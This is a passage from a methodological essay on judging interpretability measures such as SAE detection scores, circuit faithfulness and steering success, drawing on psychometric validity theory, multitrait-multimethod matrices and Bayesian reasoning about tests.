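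Setting u to 3 reverses the calculation and turns 0.24 back into 0.60. But the wider range is wrong for someone choosing between good SAEs, who needs to know how the scores relate among good SAEs. Including a few broken ones would overstate that agreement. Reliability also falls in a narrow group, so the reliabilities used in a correction should come from the group in which the researcher measured the correlation.

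### Shared procedures

Scoring several qualities with the same procedure can make unrelated qualities look like one. Suppose one language model scores each explanation for consistency, robustness and usefulness, and gives longer explanations higher scores. If length accounts for 40% of the variance in each score and the three qualities are unrelated, every pair of scores correlates at 0.40. A one-factor model then fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.63, but the factor is length. Ten more scores from the same language model would fit just as well if they had the same bias, so adding scores helps only if they come from different procedures.

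Questionnaires carry a similar risk. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated explanations for fake-review detection on six qualities, including satisfaction and cognitive load. Answers to questions about the same quality agreed well, but so did answers about different qualities. The researchers computed the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, which divides the typical correlation between questions about two different qualities by that between questions about the same quality. Many ratios exceeded the recommended limit of 0.85 to 0.90.

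The paper justifies treating the six qualities separately by citing earlier research that treats them as conceptually distinct. That may be a good reason to ask about all six, but it does not show that people's answers distinguish them. People may have formed one overall opinion of each explanation, or the shared format may have made their answers about different qualities more similar.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

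Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each, to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. The table gives invented correlations for two traits, faithfulness and readability, each measured by a judge and by a formula. The judge is a language model that rates each explanation. The formulas use activations and tokens. For example, the faithfulness formula could measure the effect of removing a concept, and the readability formula could measure the similarity of the concept's strongest tokens. Reliabilities are in brackets.

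| | Faithfulness, judge | Readability, judge | Faithfulness, formula | Readability, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, judge | (0.85) | | | |
| Readability, judge | 0.65 | (0.80) | | |
| Faithfulness, formula | 0.45 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Readability, formula | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.95) |

Campbell and Fiske start with the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, which here are 0.45 for faithfulness and 0.50 for readability. These should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are only 0.15 and 0.10 here.

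A harder test is whether the correlations between different methods' measures of the same trait exceed the correlations between different traits measured by one method. The correlation between faithfulness and readability is 0.30 for the formulas, which pass, and 0.65 for the judge, which fails. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used, which takes at least three traits to check.

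The rest of the table suggests that the judge produces most of the correlation between its faithfulness and readability scores. A researcher who had only those scores would wrongly conclude that faithful explanations are usually readable. Correcting for noise would make this mistake worse by raising the correlation from 0.65 to 0.79.

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed these requirements. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The association test was very unreliable, but noise does not explain the whole gap, because correcting for the published reliabilities raises these correlations to only 0.18 to 0.28.

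In Li and colleagues' matrix for concepts in language models, no procedure measured both faithfulness and readability, so the low correlations between the two could partly reflect the difference in procedures. Their distinction between input and output readability is better supported, because they applied the same two embedding formulas to input and output tokens and the scores still hardly correlated.

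#### When a trait is also a method

Consistency and robustness are awkward traits for a multitrait-multimethod matrix because they are partly methods. Campbell and Fiske place reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, and validity, the agreement between very different methods, at opposite ends of a continuum. A researcher who repeats a circuit search on resampled prompts, then fresh prompts, then reworded prompts moves along this continuum. No obvious point separates consistency from robustness, so the two might correlate only because the tests are alike.

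A crossed design could measure both consistency and robustness in two ways, by the overlap between circuits' edges and by the agreement between their outputs. The scores might depend more on the method than on which property is being measured, since Méloux and colleagues found that a circuit's edges can change a great deal while its error stays steady.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, propose that both the traits and the methods in the matrix may be meaningful, because a source of error in one study may be the subject of another. For example, a language-model judge's preferences are a source of error for someone studying faithfulness, but not for someone who wants explanations that language models can use. Marsh and colleagues also use several indicators for each combination of trait and method, which lets them estimate correlations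 without the noise and test Campbell and Fiske's requirements statistically.

### The same logic applied to 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the logic of the matrix on a much larger scale, running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Their results concern the capabilities and safety of models, not the quality of explanations. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, such as reasoning or bias. They dropped four benchmarks because the range of scores was too narrow, with the best and the middling models scoring almost the same, and four because they were sensitive to the format of answers. They then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

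Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. But capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability may drive many of the scores, and they did not remove its influence.

They tested how procedure affects benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The benchmarks' formats were multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, and grading by a language-model judge. They used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, against 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between judged benchmarks and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. Format and concept may be hard to separate in this set, since several refusal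 benchmarks use a judge. The result is still a reason for caution in interpretability research, where language models grade many explanations.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are meant to measure. One question in BBQ, a test of bias, says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Researchers could check a faithfulness score the same way, by testing whether it correlates more strongly with robustness scores than with other faithfulness scores.

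A negative correlation between two benchmarks can be misread as evidence that they measure separate traits. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on refusal benchmarks go with bad scores on over-refusal benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that two separate traits predicted the models' answers better than a shared one. But their shared-trait model cannot represent an inverse relationship unless they first reverse one set of scores, as they did for some other benchmarks, so a single tendency to refuse could look like two traits.

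### Common causes, networks and composites

How to interpret disagreement among the three families depends on what kind of thing the construct is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. If faithfulness is the common cause of the scores in all three families, those scores should be unrelated among equally faithful explanations. If the families still disagree after corrections for noise and range, at least one of them mostly measures something else.

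Interpretability researchers can test such causal claims more directly than psychologists can, because they can damage an explanation on purpose. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, the causal-editing score collapsed but the probing scores did not change. The accuracy of the directions therefore does not cause the probing scores, even if the two are correlated across ordinary SAEs. Constant heat maps are a more basic problem for the idea of a common cause, because faithfulness cannot explain their perfect consistency and robustness.

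Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers the causal account too demanding for the capabilities of language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Using circuits to defend the causal account of interpretability scores would also be circular if the evidence for the circuits came from those scores. Faithfulness is an easier case in one respect, because it is a relation between an explanation and a computation that researchers can inspect and alter.

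Freiesleben prefers the account of Cronbach and Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws. For example, a theory of human abilities might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. A network for faithfulness might predict that a faithful explanation stays the same after harmless changes, changes after important ones, and helps someone foresee the effect of editing the model. It might also predict that the explanation gives no advantage in a task that an ordinary probe already does well. Low correlations between the families of measures would count against the theory only where it had predicted high ones.

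When a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark before the theory, because the methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. That seems sensible for interpretability scores too, since many are noisy or sensitive to irrelevant choices. Revising the theory instead changes what "faithfulness" means. Researchers should write down the correlations they expect before they see the data, because otherwise they could adjust the theory to fit any result.

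The parts of a composite determine the construct instead of being caused by it. In their 2003 paper, Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's status, but the improved status did not cause the pay rise. The parts of a composite need not correlate, so a low Cronbach's alpha or a failed one-factor model does not count against it. Dropping a part changes the construct, whereas dropping one of several good indicators of a common cause only makes the measurement less precise.

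The "trustworthiness" of an explanation method could be defined as a weighted sum of consistency, robustness and usefulness. Disagreement between the three families of measures would then not be evidence against any of them, but it would make the total depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one method scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on these, and another scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. With equal weights, both average 0.67. Doubling the weight of usefulness gives the first method 0.55 and the second 0.68.

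The weights therefore need a justification from outside the scores, such as how well the total predicts whether people find flaws planted in a model. If the three scores are much better predictors when kept separate, combining them loses useful information.

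## How to reason when the measures disagree

Consistency, robustness and usefulness can disagree without contradicting each other because they support different steps in the reasoning from a score to a decision. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) treats validation as evaluating that reasoning. The researcher writes down each inference from the observed performance to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each.

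### From an observation to a decision

Suppose a researcher wants to use an SAE feature as an alarm for harmful requests. A language model reads the feature's description and sorts 17 of 20 passages correctly, for a detection score of 0.85. The researcher then assumes that other passages would give a similar score, that the score shows what the feature represents, and that the feature is good enough to use as an alarm.

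*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists Kane's steps as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For scores that measure a theoretical construct, Kane adds a theory-based interpretation. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* (Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues, 2021) applies this step to a health questionnaire. The table merges theory-based interpretation with extrapolation.

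| Step | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From observation to score | The score records the result correctly | Rescoring the same output, deleting or adding concept labels, checking for tiny denominators |
| From score to other conditions | Equivalent texts, prompts or random starts would give similar scores | Redrawn passages, bootstrap samples, retrained SAEs, harmless rewording |
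| From other conditions to the claimed property | The stable part of the score reflects that property | Null models, planted features, changes that should alter the result, convergent and discriminant evidence |
| From property to decision | Acting on the score works better than the alternatives | Task results against simple baselines, the cost of errors |

Self-consistency mostly supports the second step, where Hawkins and colleagues also place most evidence of reliability. Stress robustness supports two steps, because harmless changes test generalisation and important changes test the claimed property. Downstream performance supports the decision, and is evidence about the claimed property only if that property implies that the task should succeed.

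Kane warns that strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence at another. A thousand redrawn passages would not help the researcher if random networks got the same scores. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that well-supported steps may still not form a chain. Each study has to start from the previous one's conclusion, with the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone has to justify the change.

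It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion when the evidence comes from different papers. For example, high detection scores for an SAE and the successful steering by Jørgensen and Hansen do not together show that detection scores are a good way to choose features for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's result may be sound, but they chose features by how well each feature's activity matched tags on a website, not by detection scores.

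### Common patterns of disagreement

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Test that best separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent but useless | The stable part of the score is irrelevant, or the explanation is right but does not help with this task | Try the task with a known correct explanation, in a model with planted features |
| Useful but inconsistent | Several explanations work, each run fits quirks of its own sample, or almost any explanation would do | Test every run's explanation on the same new data, alongside random explanations |
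| Robust but unable to beat a null model | The score reflects the input text or the architecture, or the null model still has the property | Use a null model that removes only the claimed property |
| Faithful on average but unstable per feature | There are too few passages per feature, or features behave differently in different kinds of text | Score each feature on two draws from each of two corpora |
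| Two measures of one property disagree | One measure is faulty, they respond to different real properties, or the property is poorly defined | Damage one part of a known mechanism at a time and see which measure responds |

Chanin's artificial data give an example of the first test. Even the perfect SAE scored below some trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, so a low score on that task is weak evidence against an SAE.

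Inconsistency between useful results is harmless in some applications. For example, one method might find separate directions for speech and music, while another finds their sum and difference. Each direction from one method has a cosine of only about 0.71 with its closest match from the other, but a linear classifier can recognise speech equally well from either pair. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that classification can tolerate such mixing and that steering may need only the right group of directions; editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

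The three explanations in the last row come from Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits. In the framework's own project, two methods of finding a circuit selected almost entirely different components, and *Design Principles* argues for reporting such a disagreement as a result in its own right. Reporting each method's overlap with itself on resampled prompts would also help. If that overlap is only 0.40, noise can explain most of the disagreement when the two methods overlap by 0.35, but an overlap near zero needs another explanation.

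### How far a test should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should raise confidence in a score:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of valid scores that pass / share of invalid scores that pass)

In this example, a score is "valid" if it supports one stated claim, and all the percentages are invented. A researcher starts with even odds (a probability of 0.50) that a score is valid. If 95% of valid scores and 85% of invalid scores pass a consistency test, passing it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, which raises the probability to only 0.53. If 80% of valid scores and 10% of invalid scores pass a null-model test, passing that too multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability to 0.90.

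With these figures, the consistency test is more useful for rejecting scores than for trusting them. Only 5% of valid scores fail it, compared with 15% of invalid ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a score is valid from 0.50 to 0.25.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the test results are independent among valid scores and among invalid ones. Five independent consistency tests would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.64. If all five use the same passages and always give the same result, they raise it only to 0.53, the same as one test would.

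Dependence between tests matters more when both tests are strong. A second, independent null-model test with the same pass rates would raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. But both null-model tests might rely on a language-model judge that favours features for common words. If every score, valid or invalid, gets the same result on both tests, the probability stays at 0.90. Dependence between the original consistency and null-model tests could lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because at most 10% of invalid scores can pass both.

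Selecting a score because it passed the null-model test also weakens the evidence. If a team tries ten independent invalid scores, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, so the team has to say how many it tried.

Researchers could estimate real pass rates by running the tests on scores they already know to be valid or invalid, such as scores computed on artificial data with planted features. The estimates would apply to language models only as far as the artificial cases resemble them.

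### Different evidence for different uses

#### Comparing SAE architectures

Someone comparing SAE architectures needs to train each one from several random starts and use the same passages, corpora and grader for all of them. The difference between the architectures' average scores should be large compared with the variation between random starts. Unstable scores for individual features matter little for this comparison.

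The score also has to reflect the quality the user cares about. An autointerpretability score is a poor choice when the goal is to edit a model, because it does not depend on the SAE's directions.

#### Choosing one feature to steer

Steering success on new prompts should determine which feature to use. The prompts must be new because the feature that performs best out of 200 probably did so partly by luck. A feature doesn't need to reappear when someone retrains the SAE, because the user can keep the SAE that contains it. Description scores are useful only for making a shortlist, and for that they need to be stable for individual features, as in the check that van der Ben and colleagues proposed.

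Side effects matter as well. Barez and colleagues suggest a measure of specificity:

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / sum of the sizes of the effects on the target and control behaviours

A feature with an effect of 0.60 on its target and 0.05 on each of four control behaviours has a specificity of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. With 40 such controls, the same feature would have a specificity of 0.23. Specificity can therefore rank features tested on the same controls but is hard to compare between papers.

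Successful steering shows that a feature is useful for changing the model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that it does not show that the model itself uses the feature's direction to represent the concept.

#### Making a claim about a mechanism

A claim about how a model produces a behaviour needs evidence from interventions and a serious search for alternatives. Barez and colleagues give two measures for a proposed set of components:

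necessity = 1 − (performance without the components / full performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those components / full performance

Perfect necessity and sufficiency scores can still leave the mechanism unclear. In the invented Mary-and-John model with components A, B and C, removing A leaves B and C, which cancel out, so A's necessity is 1. A alone restores the full preference, so its sufficiency is also 1. B has the same scores but follows a different rule for choosing the name. Changing the order of the names and recording each component's contribution would distinguish the two rules.

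A component can also have a necessity of zero and still be part of the mechanism, because another component may take over when the first is missing.

### Stating the assumptions behind causal claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) proposes that papers state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. Evidence identifies a causal claim if, under stated assumptions, it rules out the rival claims. For the Mary-and-John circuit, one such assumption is that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. Lin and Liu borrow the practice from econometrics, where researchers routinely debate each other's assumptions openly.

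Authors would have to state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and, if so, how they identify the cause. In the main text, they would list their assumptions and the reasons for believing them. They would test each core assumption, show how their conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what follows if key assumptions fail.

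Lin and Liu supported the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers, most of them well known. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Three more did so with caveats, and two clearly distinguished validation from identification.

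The second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers partly disclosed their assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They chose the first ten papers deliberately and do not claim to know how common the problem is.

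The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the exact rate. In the invented model, a researcher who has to write "no other component could produce this result" has a reason to look for B. But Lin and Liu acknowledge that such a sentence could become boilerplate, so requiring researchers to test their assumptions matters more than requiring the section heading. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model checks whether a paper provides evidence for each item on a list of basic requirements for circuit claims. The tool could catch a missing test, but it may miss a badly designed one if it checks only the written explanation.

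### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim might be that certain activations predict when a model refuses a request. An interventional claim might be that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it actually answered.

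Interpretability researchers can test counterfactuals by rerunning a network on the same prompt with one component changed, which nobody can do with a patient. They still have to decide what to hold fixed and what to replace the component with.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% interval 44% to 63%) were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. In a typical example, a probe can read a property from a model's activations, and the paper reports that the model "encodes" the property.

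The figure depends heavily on how Joshi, Mueller and colleagues classified words. They counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information, and "the circuit" to mean the one they found. Treating 12 such cases as harmless lowers the figure to 47%. A language model made the main classifications. When seven models, including that one, classified the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56). All seven used the same instructions, so even perfect agreement would not show that those instructions match what readers understand. The study is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also present it that way.

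A method can work on the test data and fail elsewhere, and stated assumptions help predict when it will fail. This is a strong argument against treating success on a practical task as enough, as some researchers do, when the method is a safety monitor that will face new kinds of attack. The argument is weaker for a one-off use in which the test cases closely match the real ones.

### Profiles or a single score

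A profile reports several results side by side instead of adding them up. Barez and colleagues recommend one with five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They say that strong methods should do well on all five. That is too strict for some uses, since a feature can be useful for steering even if it would not reappear in a retrained SAE. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring all five takes a lot of resources and that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis.

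Mechanistic Validity also rejects a total score and holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension, so a researcher can't make up for a missing null model with more reruns. However, using the lowest of several measured scores as the overall score would bias it downward. If an explanation's true score is 0.70 on each of five dimensions and every measurement has an independent standard error of 0.10, the lowest result will average about 0.58. Reynolds avoids this problem by labeling each inference as supported, defeated or unresolved, which also separates a failed test from one that nobody has run.

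Profiles can still be too coarse. Lee and colleagues rate SAEs, attention, probing and a type of model built around human concepts on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and find that none meets all three standards. SAEs fail on reproducibility, but a single mark cannot show that an SAE's average detection score may be stable while the ranking of its features is not.

The main argument for a combined score is that someone eventually has to choose a method. A person who reads separate scores also weighs them, perhaps without noticing, and can emphasise whichever score favours a preferred method. Averaging also reduces noise if the scores measure the same thing. But a general-purpose total needs weights that suit every user. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), which grades AI systems on eight dimensions, sets no default weights because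 the right ones depend on the context.

A decision rule for one stated use has most of the benefits of a combined score. For steering, a team could exclude features with side effects above a set limit, require the rest to beat random features and prompting, and then choose the one that steers best on new prompts. The team could fix this rule before seeing the results, and publish every feature's score on each measure so that someone with a different purpose can apply other limits.
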